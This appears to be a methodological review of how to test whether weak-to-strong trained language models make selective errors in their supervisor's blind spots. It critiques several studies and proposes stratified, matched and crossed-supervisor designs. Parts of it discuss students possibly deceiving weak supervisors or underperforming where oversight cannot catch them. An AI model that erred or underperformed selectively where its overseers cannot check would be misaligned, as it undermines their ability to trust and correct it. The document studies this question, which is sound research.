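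In preference optimisation with SimPO, the supervisor supplies an ordering instead of a probability. The extra term has half the weight of the main one, so it can slow the student's recovery but cannot outweigh a correct ordering on the same example. When the supervisor's ordering is wrong, the extra term reinforces the mistake, and all such inputs lie in the blind spot. Yang and colleagues found that scores in this setting rose consistently when they increased the conflict weight from 0.25 to 0.5, which is what this reinforcement would produce.

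The implicit conflict avoids the problem because the helpfulness examples are separate from the supervisor's labels. Its results are therefore the better evidence, although the margin explanation could still account for them.

### Results without a conflict, and single runs

Yang and colleagues also looked for selective errors in students with no second goal. They counted the inputs that the ceiling model got right and these students got wrong, then calculated the share classed as known to the ceiling model but unknown to the supervisor. Most of these shares were well above zero and rose with the capability gap, though they were lower than the shares for students with conflicting goals.

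In this comparison, the student's errors may simply reflect mistakes in the supervisor's labels, and a stronger base model gets right more of the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. The paper concedes that "we cannot fully disentangle this cause" from more active deception. Comparing a student under conflict with a no-conflict student is meant to solve this problem, since both learn from the same faulty labels.

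That comparison is also limited because Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Two students trained the same way on the same labels will still differ on some inputs, for instance because they saw the examples in a different order. Some of the new errors would therefore have appeared without any conflict, and predictions are most likely to change on inputs with thin margins.

Running the no-conflict training twice would show how large this effect is. Researchers could treat the second student as the one under conflict and calculate its deception score. If that were also 0.4, a score of 0.4 under conflict would be unremarkable. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) shows that a repeat run has an advantage over margins alone. On eight datasets, comparing two runs was better than a single model's uncertainty at identifying which predictions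 retraining would flip.

The small number of new errors also makes the score less precise. Most students in the first set of experiments were over 90% accurate, so each made at most a few hundred errors on the 4,000 test inputs. If 100 of these were new and the true share in the region were 40%, the score would typically vary by about 0.05 from sampling alone, before any variation between training runs. This is too small to cast doubt on the broad rise with capability, but it makes differences between individual pairs of models hard to interpret.

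### A blind-spot metric without a ceiling model

Osooli and colleagues studied a wider range of training methods. The supervisor was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. They took 15,000 comparisons from each of two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each sample into equal thirds for training the supervisor, training the student and testing. They averaged their results over three runs.

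The supervisor learned from human preferences through either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). SFT trains a model to reproduce the preferred responses, while RLHF trains it to produce responses that a learned reward model scores highly. The student learned from the supervisor's preferences through either SFT or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the counterpart of RLHF. Combining the two supervisor methods with the two student methods gives four pipelines on each dataset.

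To measure a model's preference, they calculated the average log-probability per token that it gives to each response and converted the difference into a probability *p* for the response that people preferred. Their main metric counts errors on which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor unsure:

blind-spot score = (student errors with student's p < 0.5 − τ and supervisor's p within τ of 0.5) / (all student errors)

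At τ = 0.25, the student must be below 0.25 and the supervisor between 0.25 and 0.75. The highest score was 0.457, for an RLHF supervisor and an RLAIF student on PKU-SafeRLHF. The highest on HH-RLHF was 0.162, for an SFT supervisor and an RLAIF student. Across the eight settings, the score had a rank correlation of 0.929 with the variance of the student's confidence, or 0.893 without the most extreme setting. Osooli and colleagues propose this variance as an early warning of deception.

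They consider it a practical advantage that the metric needs no ceiling model. But without one, nothing shows that the student could have answered correctly. This is a serious concern here because the students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the test comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. The probability a model gives to a response depends on wording and style as well as harmfulness, so it may be a poor measure of what the model knows about harm. A ceiling model trained and scored in the same way might have done no better, in which case none of the recorded errors would show a student failing at something it could do.

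Ambiguous comparisons and wrong labels, which are common in HH-RLHF, also stay in the count.

### What the spread of confidence explains

Osooli and colleagues do not report how much of the test the blind spot covers, but the variances they report for the supervisors give a rough estimate. If the supervisor's probabilities follow a bell curve centred on one half, the blind spot contains about 95% of PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the estimate is 87% for the SFT supervisor and 74% for the RLHF supervisor. By these estimates, the blind spot covers most of the test, so nearly any confident error will fall inside it.

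The confidence threshold creates a second problem. A student with widely spread probabilities has more of them below 0.25 than a student whose probabilities stay near one half, whatever the supervisor does. The variance and the blind-spot score would then rise together because of how the score is defined.

The predicted scores in the table assume that the student's probabilities also follow a bell curve centred on one half, and that the student's confident errors are unrelated to the supervisor's uncertainty.

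| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Student variance | Predicted score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.088 | 0.379 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.041 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
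| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.050 | 0.195 | 0.073 |

The predicted scores are calculated assuming no clustering, yet they have a perfect rank correlation with student variance. A correlation of 0.929 is therefore not evidence that variance predicts selective errors. The p-value of 0.001 also assumes that the eight settings are independent, but each supervisor trained two of the students.

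In seven settings, the reported score is lower than the prediction, so confident errors were rarer in the blind spot than they would have been if unrelated to the supervisor's uncertainty. The exception is the peak score of 0.457, where the student gave extreme probabilities more often than expected under a bell curve. Osooli and colleagues also report that in 48.6% of this student's errors, the student was confident and the supervisor was not confidently right. Using that figure instead of the bell curve raises the prediction to about 0.47, slightly above the reported score.

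These calculations treat the reported variance as the spread of confidence across inputs. Osooli and colleagues say it is a different quantity, which comes from repeated relabelling. But they also report the students' spread of confidence across the test, and those figures match the square roots of the variances to within 0.007 if the rows for each dataset are read in reverse order. The two quantities are therefore probably the same in practice.

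RLAIF students scored highest on both datasets, but with an RLHF supervisor on one and an SFT supervisor on the other. From this, Osooli and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's training affects where its blind spots lie. Their covariances point to a more specific reason. The confidence of the two highest-scoring students correlated with their supervisors' confidence at only 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.56 to 0.95 in the other six settings. A student that follows its supervisor closely tends to be confident where the supervisor is confident, so few of its confident errors count as blind-spot errors, even if it has copied many of the supervisor's mistakes.

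## Comparing inputs matched for difficulty

Yang et al. and Osooli et al. both calculated the share of a student's errors that fall in the supervisor's blind spot. A more direct test of shared difficulty would compare the student's error rates inside and outside the blind spot on equally hard inputs. If the student and supervisor err together only because of difficulty, the two rates should be equal. However, imperfect matching for difficulty can easily create a difference larger than the one researchers are looking for.

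### Stratification, matching and regression

Stratification means sorting inputs into classes of similar difficulty and comparing the student's error rates inside and outside the blind spot within each class. In the earlier three-class example of 10,000 inputs, the student's overall error rate is 23.3% inside the blind spot and 5.1% outside it. Within each class, the two rates are equal, at 1% for easy inputs, 10% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones.

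Researchers can match each blind-spot input with an equally difficult input from outside the blind spot, but there may not be enough partners. The hard class has 700 inputs in the blind spot and only 300 outside, so 400 have no partner. If researchers pair those 400 with medium inputs, the student's error rate is 23.3% in the blind spot and 14.9% among the partners, even though difficulty alone causes the gap. They can avoid this by limiting how much partners may differ in difficulty, but then they have to drop the 400 inputs or use some partners more than once.

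Regression fits an equation to all the inputs at once, for example:

log-odds of a student error = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if in the blind spot, otherwise 0) + β₂ × difficulty

The coefficient β₁ measures the excess in the blind spot at a given difficulty. The equation assumes that difficulty has a linear effect. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) warn in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* that adjusting for a variable's linear effect is not the same as adjusting for the variable. In the three-class example, the student's log-odds of error rise by 2.4 as its error rate goes from 1% to 10%, but by only 2.2 as it goes from 10% to 50%, so a straight line through the error rates would fit badly. Using the log-odds of those rates as the measure of difficulty would solve the problem.

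Regression can also adjust for several properties together, such as difficulty, topic and length, whereas stratification soon produces too many groups to be practical. In a medical example from *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2*, sex, smoking status and six bands of body mass index produce 36 groups. One solution is to stratify by a propensity score that combines the properties, here the estimated probability that an input falls in the blind spot. In simulations, Adelson, McCoach and colleagues (2017), in *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences*, found that a score can fail to reduce bias, or even increase it, if it leaves out variables strongly related to both group membership and the outcome. Difficulty is such a variable, so adjusting for topic and length alone could increase bias.

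### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. An odds ratio divides the odds inside the blind spot by the odds outside it, so a ratio of 1 means no clustering. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which two statisticians devised in 1959 for studies of disease, combines the comparisons from all classes into one figure:

odds ratio = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

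In each class, *a* and *b* are the numbers of blind-spot inputs that the student gets wrong and right, *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers outside the blind spot, and *n* is the total number of inputs. The table applies the formula to the three-class example, first with difficulty as the only cause and then with a student whose error rate is five percentage points higher inside the blind spot in every class.

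| Class | Inputs in the blind spot | Student errors there, null | Student errors there, 5 extra points | Odds ratio, null | Odds ratio, 5 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 3 | 18 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| Medium | 900 | 90 | 135 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Hard | 700 | 350 | 385 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| All, ignoring class (crude) | 1,900 | 443 | 538 | 5.60 | 7.28 |
| All, Mantel-Haenszel | 1,900 | 443 | 538 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

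The crude ratio is high in both cases, and someone who saw only the 7.28 could not tell that most of it comes from difficulty. The stratified ratio is 1.00 under the null and 1.54 with the real effect. A 95% confidence interval around 1.54 would run from about 1.3 to 1.8 with 10,000 inputs but from about 0.9 to 2.6 with 1,000, so a test with 1,000 inputs could easily miss the effect.

A single odds ratio also hides differences between classes. An increase of five percentage points in the error rate multiplies the odds of an error by more than six on easy inputs, where the student rarely fails, but by only 1.22 on hard ones. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference in percentage points, weighting each class by its number of blind-spot inputs. In this example, that average is five points.

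### Lessons from exam questions

The ratio is widely used in educational testing. Suppose an arithmetic question is about cricket scores, and candidates who have never watched cricket do worse on it. They may be weaker at arithmetic, so test developers compare candidates with the same total score. If those who don't know cricket still do worse, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF). Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, describe how to use the ratio for this purpose at the Educational Testing Service, a large American exam organisation. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, which is the overall difference between groups before matching. The crude ratio of 5.60 corresponds to impact.

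A test of selective errors treats inputs as exam candidates, reference models as the exam questions, and the student model as the question being checked for differential item functioning (DIF). An input's total score is then the number of reference models that answer it correctly. Researchers can reuse decades of work on how DIF tests fail, with the number of reference models in place of the length of the exam.

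ETS also has conventions for how large an effect must be to matter. According to Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a statistically significant effect counts as slight to moderate from 0.43 log-odds units (an odds ratio of about 1.54) and as moderate to large from 0.64 (about 1.90), with a stricter significance test for the larger category. The five-point effect in the example would only just reach the lower category. ETS set these thresholds for exams, and they have no special meaning for AI models. Falling below a threshold is also poor evidence that an effect is absent. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for the upper category often misses DIF even in large samples.

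Briggs points out in *Differential Item Functioning* that DIF is necessary but not sufficient for a question to be unfair. Likewise, an excess of student errors that remains after matching could be inherited error, but need not be.

### Classes that are too broad

Suppose researchers sort the 10,000 inputs into only two classes, easy and not easy, with medium and hard inputs merged in the second. Hard inputs then make up 44% of the merged class inside the blind spot but 12.5% of it outside. The student errs on 27.5% of the merged class inside the blind spot and 15% outside, and the stratified ratio is 2.12 although difficulty is still the only cause. This false effect is larger than the real one and would fall in ETS's upper category.

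Epidemiologists call this residual confounding, which occurs when researchers adjust for a variable but leave some of its influence in place. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* describes dividing a continuous variable into categories as an extreme form of measurement error, because it treats different values as the same.

A common rule of thumb is to use five classes of equal size, which Adelson and colleagues say can remove over 90% of the bias from a measured variable. The rule would fail in the three-class example. The hardest fifth would contain 1,000 medium inputs and 1,000 hard ones, and the null alone would give a ratio of 1.74. Stratifying would reduce the standardised difference from 18.2 to 8.4 percentage points, removing only about half of the bias, because three of the five classes would cover easy inputs, where the student makes few errors, and only one would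 cover the hard inputs, where it makes most of its errors.

Ten equal classes, the number Kordi and colleagues used for their benchmarks, would separate the easy, medium and hard inputs perfectly. But real inputs within the hardest tenth still differ in difficulty. If the hard class contains the two hidden groups described earlier, on which the student errs 20% and 80% of the time, the ratio under the null is 1.70 even when all three classes are correctly identified. Researchers should make the classes narrowest where the student makes most of its errors. If the ratio keeps falling as they divide those classes further, the matching is probably still too coarse.

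### Noisy estimates of difficulty

Narrow classes are useful only if researchers can place inputs in them accurately. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In the paper's simulation, adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which tracked the temperature only roughly, left a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 simulated datasets.

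Difficulty estimates from a few models have the same weakness. The table shows what would happen in the three-class example if researchers sorted inputs by how many retrained copies of the ceiling model got each one wrong. It assumes that each copy is exactly as likely as the student to get a given input wrong, and that all the models' errors on that input are independent.

| Information used to match inputs | Expected odds ratio under the null |
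|---|---|
| None (crude ratio) | 5.60 |
| Answers from 1 copy | 3.90 |
| Answers from 10 copies | 1.58 |
| Answers from 50 copies | 1.07 |
| True difficulty | 1.00 |

With ten copies, the null alone still produces a slightly larger ratio than the five-point effect did with perfect matching. Among inputs that none of the ten copies gets wrong, 54% of those inside the blind spot are really medium inputs, compared with 12% of those outside. Inputs with the same score therefore still differ in difficulty, because the supervisor's failure is a sign that an input is harder than its score suggests. *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) describes the same problem in exams, where groups with equal scores may differ in true ability, which makes a fair question look unfair.

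Westfall and Yarkoni found that the rate of false positives rises with sample size, because a larger sample makes even a spurious difference statistically significant. With ten copies, the standard test would wrongly reject the null in roughly a third of tests with 1,000 inputs and in almost every test with 10,000. Fixing this would require better estimates of difficulty.

Research on exams gives mixed advice about how finely to match when scores are noisy. *Thin Versus Thick Matching in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF* (Donoghue and Allen, 1993) compared treating each total score as its own class with pooling neighbouring scores. For exams of five or ten questions, separate classes gave very poor results and tended to flag fair questions. *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure* (Socha, DeMars and colleagues, 2015) recommends separate classes whenever feasible,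 after removing suspect questions from the score. This suggests that with only five or ten reference models, neither approach will give a reliable estimate.

The obvious remedy is to use more copies, but training 50 large models is expensive. A cheaper option might be a classifier that predicts whether a strong model knows the answer to a question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained one on ARC science questions alone and found that it generalised somewhat to other subjects and difficulty levels, including school mathematics. The classifier's mistakes would add more noise. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the noise in each measure and account for it if the models' assumptions hold.

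Researchers can also measure the remaining confounding by leaving one ceiling copy out of the difficulty estimate and analyzing it in place of the student. This copy never saw the supervisor's labels, so its stratified ratio should be about 1 if the matching works. In the example with ten reference copies, an eleventh would have a ratio of about 1.58, so a similar ratio for the student should not be interpreted as selectivity.

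### Too few easy inputs that defeat the supervisor

The most informative inputs are easy ones that the supervisor gets wrong, because the student should almost never fail on them if difficulty explains its errors. These inputs are scarce, however. The easy class has 300 blind-spot inputs, on which the null predicts three student errors. A test of 1,000 inputs would include 30 of them, with 0.3 expected errors, so a single student error could greatly change the result for that class.

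If the supervisor gets every easy input right, the easy class has no blind-spot inputs and adds zero to both sums in the Mantel-Haenszel formula. The final ratio then describes only the harder classes, but readers cannot tell this from the ratio alone. *Statistical matching for conservation science* gives a similar example. If the only intact habitat is on mountain tops and every mountain top is protected, there is no unprotected habitat to compare with, so researchers cannot separate the effect of protection from the effect of location.

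Researchers should report how many inputs each class has inside and outside the blind spot, and limit their conclusions to classes with enough of both. They can also collect more of the scarce inputs by running the supervisor on a much larger pool and keeping every easy input in its blind spot. This doesn't bias the odds ratio within a class if they choose inputs by difficulty and the supervisor's performance, not by the student's answers. It does change the crude error rates, so those should still come from the original test.

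### Matching that hides the effect

The problems so far mostly create false effects, but matching can also hide real ones if the reference models share the student's suspect behaviour, as happened with the random forests that Jo and colleagues trained. In the example with the five-point effect, if the reference models were retrained copies of the student, they would get easy inputs in the blind spot wrong 6% of the time instead of 1%. Researchers would then match those inputs with ones outside the blind spot that the copies also get wrong 6% of the time, and would find no excess errors.

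A mixed pool can mislead in a different way. Luppescu (1993), in *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined*, simulated an exam in which half the questions were unfairly hard for one group. Some of the fair questions seemed to favour that group when compared with the average question, and the true pattern became clear only when Luppescu used the fair questions as the standard. Likewise, if half the reference models share the student's behaviour, the student's excess will look smaller than it is, and the unaffected models will seem unusually good in the blind spot.

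Test developers often respond by removing the questions that show DIF and matching again. Zwick found that this helps when the unfairness mostly favors one group but can make detection worse when it is balanced. For AI models, starting with ceiling copies is safer, although they share the student's base model and any habits it already had. Researchers could therefore repeat the analysis with models from other developers. An excess that appears only in the second comparison may reflect a gap in the base model's knowledge or a habit from its earlier training, so it is weak evidence that the supervision caused it.

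Researchers can also hide the effect by matching on one of its consequences. If the student underperforms in the blind spot, its confidence in the correct answer will probably be lower there too. Matching on that confidence would then compare its blind-spot answers with other answers on which it is equally unsure, and much of the excess error would vanish. Yu and colleagues call a variable on the path between cause and effect a mediator. To avoid this problem, researchers can match only on properties that the suspected behaviour could not have changed. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a study of the effect of adding a second goal could match on the no-conflict student's margins, which that goal had not influenced, but not on the margins of the student under conflict.

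Selecting inputs by the models' results distorts the comparison even more. Suppose that, to save effort, researchers review only inputs that at least one of the two models got wrong. In the three-class example, the student errs on 23.3% of the selected inputs inside the blind spot and on 100% of those outside it, because an input that the supervisor got right is selected only if the student got it wrong. Yu and colleagues use the term "collider" for a variable that two others both influence. Selecting on a collider can create or reverse an association.

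### How strong an unmeasured difference would have to be

No study can measure everything that makes an input hard, but researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured property would have to be to explain their result. In the example with the real effect, the student errs on 28.3% of blind-spot inputs, compared with the 23.3% that difficulty predicts, which is 1.21 times as many. The E-value, a common summary of this kind, is

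E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

where R is the ratio of the two rates. With R = 1.21, E is about 1.7. Within classes of equal measured difficulty, an unmeasured property could explain the whole excess if it were 1.7 times as common inside the blind spot as outside and made the student 1.7 times as likely to err. A weaker link on one side would require a stronger link on the other.

Whether an E-value of 1.7 is reassuring depends on what researchers might have missed. The two hidden groups in the hard class would easily be enough to explain the association, because the harder group is almost four times as common inside the blind spot as outside, and the student errs on it four times as often as on the other group. Yu and colleagues note serious criticisms of E-values, including that they tend to understate residual confounding. Comparing the E-value with the strength of the associations for properties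 that researchers did measure, such as topic or length, would make it more informative.

### The minimum a study should report

A study that claims to find selective errors should report at least the following:

- how it defines the blind spot, which it should fix before examining the student's errors, and how much of the test the blind spot covers
- the student's error rates inside and outside the blind spot, with the number of inputs behind each
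- the same two rates for a ceiling model
- the student's two rates within each difficulty class, with the number of inputs, the stratified odds ratio and the average difference
- which models supplied the difficulty estimates, and the stratified ratio for a ceiling copy left out of them
- how much the results vary between repeated training runs.

The first three items require little beyond a standard weak-to-strong experiment. The difficulty classes and repeated runs take more work, but without them a reader cannot tell whether an excess is larger than imperfect matching and random variation would produce.

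None of the three weak-to-strong studies that compared students' errors with their supervisors' reports everything needed for a comparison matched for difficulty. Yang and colleagues did not compare the student's error rate on inputs that only the ceiling model gets right with its rate on equally easy inputs that the supervisor also gets right, and their results come from single runs. Osooli and colleagues did not use a ceiling model or report the size of the blind spot.

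Goel and colleagues come closest, because their four groups of inputs show the student's accuracy separately for inputs the ceiling model got right and inputs it got wrong. Their published averages imply a crude odds ratio of about 27, which falls to about 9 after stratifying by the ceiling model's result. That is still large, but one answer from one ceiling model is a very noisy measure of difficulty. In the invented example, the same adjustment left a ratio of 3.90 when the true value was 1. The averages also combine 15 tasks that differ in difficulty, so difficulty that the adjustment missed could explain some or all of the remaining ratio.

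## Comparing the same input under different supervision

Comparing two students on the same input avoids the need to match different inputs for difficulty, which always leaves some doubt about how well they match. If both students start as copies of one base model, train on the same examples and differ only in the source of their labels, each input is equally hard for both. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference in their errors comes from the supervision.

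### How difficulty cancels

In the Rasch model, a student with ability θ answers an input of difficulty *b* correctly with log-odds θ − *b*. For students A and B on the same input, the difference in log-odds is

(θA − b) − (θB − b) = θA − θB

Difficulty cancels out of the difference between two models on the same input, so it doesn't need to be measured. If the item response model also gives each input a discrimination *a*, the difference becomes *a* × (θA − θB). Difficulty still cancels, but the gap is wider on inputs that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

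A single answer is only right or wrong, so it doesn't reveal a student's log-odds on that input. Researchers can instead count the inputs that exactly one of the two students gets wrong. Under the Rasch model, the number that only A gets wrong divided by the number that only B gets wrong estimates e^(θB − θA), however hard the inputs are.

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) used the cancellation to study language gaps. They gave about 80 models the same questions in English and in one of 13 other languages. On questions that required no local knowledge, the models' estimated ability was on average 0.79 log-odds units higher in English. Results on questions about local culture were mixed, but after the researchers subtracted the general English advantage, the local language had the advantage in 98% of model-language combinations.

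Zhang and colleagues assume that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged. A clumsy translation, or one that gives away the answer, would violate this assumption, so they had native speakers check the translated cultural questions. Comparing two students on identical text doesn't require this assumption, but both students must start from the same base model. Otherwise *b* could differ between them and would not cancel.

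### Which supervisor errors students repeat

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with supervisors of various sizes. Agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that students imitated some mistakes. Larger students had more capacity to imitate, but they agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did.

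Neither result separates imitation from shared difficulty. The language tasks had two options, so any student error on an input the supervisor also got wrong counted as agreement, even if the student had not copied it. The decline with size could mean that fewer inputs are hard for larger models.

Their experiments with artificial labels are better evidence, because the labels changed while the base model and test inputs stayed the same. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate. Depending on the version, they flipped labels at random, or on the inputs that were longest, that were shortest, that the ceiling model was least confident about, or that it most confidently got right. The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely between versions, even though every set of labels was equally accurate. Students picked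 up errors on the longest inputs much faster than a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivially easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt. Students then recovered almost none of the performance gap (0.002 on average, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks).

The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment in 2024 with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student recovered part of the gap on all 21 datasets where the models did not already score almost perfectly. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would have recovered none of the gap, so imitation was incomplete on each of these datasets. However, these averages do not show which mistakes the student repeated.

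Theorists have since tried to predict which of a supervisor's errors a student will copy. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student does not replicate errors that fall outside its own main internal features, however closely it fits the training labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression and finds that a student inherits the supervisor's error in full along the directions it learns and suppresses it along the others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* extends this kind of analysis to several supervisors and shows that the most accurate one may not be the best teacher for a given student.

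An older line of theory gives only a total. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises it as

student error ≤ supervisor error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit is the remaining distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a correction term. The bound limits how much error the student has, but not where that error falls. The paper also notes that such analyses typically ignore the statistical dependence that training creates between the two models, which is exactly what a test of inherited error has to measure.

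If the newer results for simplified learners carry over to language models, students should inherit mistakes that follow a recognisable property of the input, such as its topic, and filter out scattered mistakes.

### Two supervisors with different blind spots

Suppose twins of equal ability do the same homework. One gets help from a parent who knows no physics, and the other from a parent who knows no history. If each twin does worse than the other in the subject their helper doesn't know, the difficulty of the subjects cannot explain the difference.

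In the equivalent experiment, researchers train two copies of one base model, student A on supervisor A's labels and student B on supervisor B's. They then test both students on inputs that only one supervisor gets wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Test inputs | Student A's error rate | Student B's error rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only supervisor A wrong | 18% | 10% | +8 points |
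| Only supervisor B wrong | 9% | 17% | −8 points |

On average, a student errs 8 percentage points more often in its own supervisor's blind spot than the other student does on the same inputs. Shared difficulty cannot produce this gap, because it would raise both students' error rates on those inputs equally. Ambiguous inputs and wrong answer keys also cancel out if the supervisors don't influence the students, since both students are graded against the same key. If one student were simply weaker, it would do worse in both supervisors' blind spots.

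The reversal between rows is important because the same averaging can give a positive effect without it. Suppose student A's log-odds of error are 0.5 higher than student B's on every input, and the inputs that only supervisor A gets wrong happen to be harder. Student B errs on 50% of those and 10% of the inputs that only supervisor B gets wrong, while student A errs on 62% and 15.5%. Student A is worse in both rows, by 12 points and 5.5 points. The averaging now gives an effect of about 3 points, although neither student is especially prone to errors where its own supervisor fails.

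Comparing the students input by input would avoid this mistake. Suppose each row of the table covers 1,000 test inputs. If both students err on 60 of the inputs that only supervisor A gets wrong, then student A alone errs on 120 and student B alone errs on 40, a ratio of 3 to 1. If both err on 50 of the inputs that only supervisor B gets wrong, the ratio there is 1 to 3. In the example with a uniformly weaker student, the ratio would be about 1.65 to 1 in both rows.

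With these counts, a 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about 6 to 10 points. This interval would account for uncertainty from sampling inputs but not for variation between training runs, so researchers should train several students on each supervisor's labels.

The design gives no information about inputs that both supervisors get wrong, which are probably the hardest ones. It also needs inputs that only one supervisor gets wrong, and similar models may provide few of these. The experiments by Goel and colleagues might already contain suitable data, since each of their students had four supervisors.

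### Control arms for inherited error

Inherited error could produce the whole 8-point effect. Suppose that, without supervisor influence, both students would err on 10% of the inputs that only supervisor A gets wrong and 9% of those that only supervisor B gets wrong. If each student also copies about 9% of the mistakes its own supervisor makes on inputs the student would otherwise have gotten right, student A's error rate on the first set rises from 10% to 18% and student B's on the second rises from 9% to 17%, as in the table.

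But the excess may not come from the wrong labels themselves, because student A might also learn from how supervisor A's confidence varies between topics. Researchers can separate these possibilities by training extra versions of student A, each on altered labels, and testing them on the same inputs that only supervisor A gets wrong.

| Change to student A's training labels | If its error rate stays near 18% | If its error rate falls to about 10% |
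|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels that supervisor A gets wrong | Something in A's other labels causes the excess | A's wrong labels cause it |
| Remove those training inputs | A's other labels, or the lack of practice, could cause it | A's wrong labels are needed for it |
| Use correct labels with random errors at A's error rate | Label noise of any kind is enough | It matters where A's errors fall |

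The ceiling model that Yang and colleagues used is trained with every label replaced, which also removes the supervisor's uncertainty on the examples it labeled correctly. Correcting only the wrong labels is a narrower change. Researchers can narrow it further by correcting the answer but keeping the confidence, so that a label of 0.4 for the right answer becomes 0.6. The labels then still show where the supervisor is unsure. If the excess remains, the student may be responding to that information, or it may have learned to give low-confidence answers on the same inputs.

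Removing labels also leaves the student with no practice on inputs of that kind. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct solutions, the models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as without training, or slightly worse. Another experimental arm that removes equally hard inputs from outside the blind spot would show how much of the excess comes from having fewer hard examples in general.

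Random errors may still raise the student's error rate slightly on all inputs. So if the student made extra errors only in supervisor A's blind spot, that would suggest that the location of A's errors, rather than their number, was the cause.

### Judges with different blind spots

Yue and Vance (2026) ran a large comparison of this kind in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. Unlike in plain weak-to-strong training, the supervisors were mostly about as large as the students and judged the students' answers during training. The two students, Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". A student earned 1 point if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and half a point for "I don't know".

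The researchers measured how often a trained student declined to answer a new question that it had answered correctly before training. For each pair of judges, they compared questions where only one judge would have rejected the student's original, correct answer. At the strictest setting, where each judge accepted about 35% of answers, students declined more often when their own judge would have rejected the answer than when the other judge would have. This held for 43 of 44 pairs.

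The effect averaged 23 percentage points. This measure adds the differences in the two rows instead of averaging them, so the equivalent figure for the invented example is 16. The effect was still 21 points after Yue and Vance adjusted for the student's original confidence and other predictors of whether its answer was right. At the judges' default threshold, where they rejected far fewer correct answers, the effect was only about 3 points and appeared in 19 of 31 pairs.

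To find out what caused the refusals, Yue and Vance looked at one category, the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Among the 750 training questions, each student could correctly answer twelve about such capitals. Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. They then looked at questions about former-state capitals that the students had known but that were not in the training data. Llama students refused 5% of these questions when a fairly lenient grader accepted all twelve training answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

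With a stricter grader, the refusal rate rose from 31% to 97% for Llama and from 15% to 76% for Qwen. This comparison is close to the arm where the supervisor's wrong labels are corrected, and it shows that a few wrong verdicts can be enough to create a blind spot in the student.

Random rejections explain only part of the loss. Llama students trained with strict judges refused 89% to 98% of the known former-state capitals, and Qwen students refused 53% to 82%. When the researchers instead added random rejections to a correct answer key, students that said "I don't know" just as often overall refused 50% of those capitals for Llama and 19% for Qwen.

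Another pair of arms tested whether students inherit errors that follow a visible pattern. In one, the grader rejected most correct answers to certain kinds of question, such as those about a person's occupation. In the other, it concentrated its rejections on a random half of the questions of every kind. The effect on new questions was 77% to 87% as large as on training questions in the first arm and about 4% as large in the second, a difference that the theory of inherited error predicts.

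The effect of accepting wrong answers carried over to new questions much less. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges would have, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. A student learns little it can use on other questions when a judge accepts one false answer, but it learns a rule when the judge rejects several answers of the same kind.

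Students also applied the rule more widely than their judges did. At the strictest setting, Llama students refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that their own judge would have accepted. A crossed design that assigns each input to a blind spot separately can understate inheritance, because some inherited errors fall on inputs the supervisor gets right.

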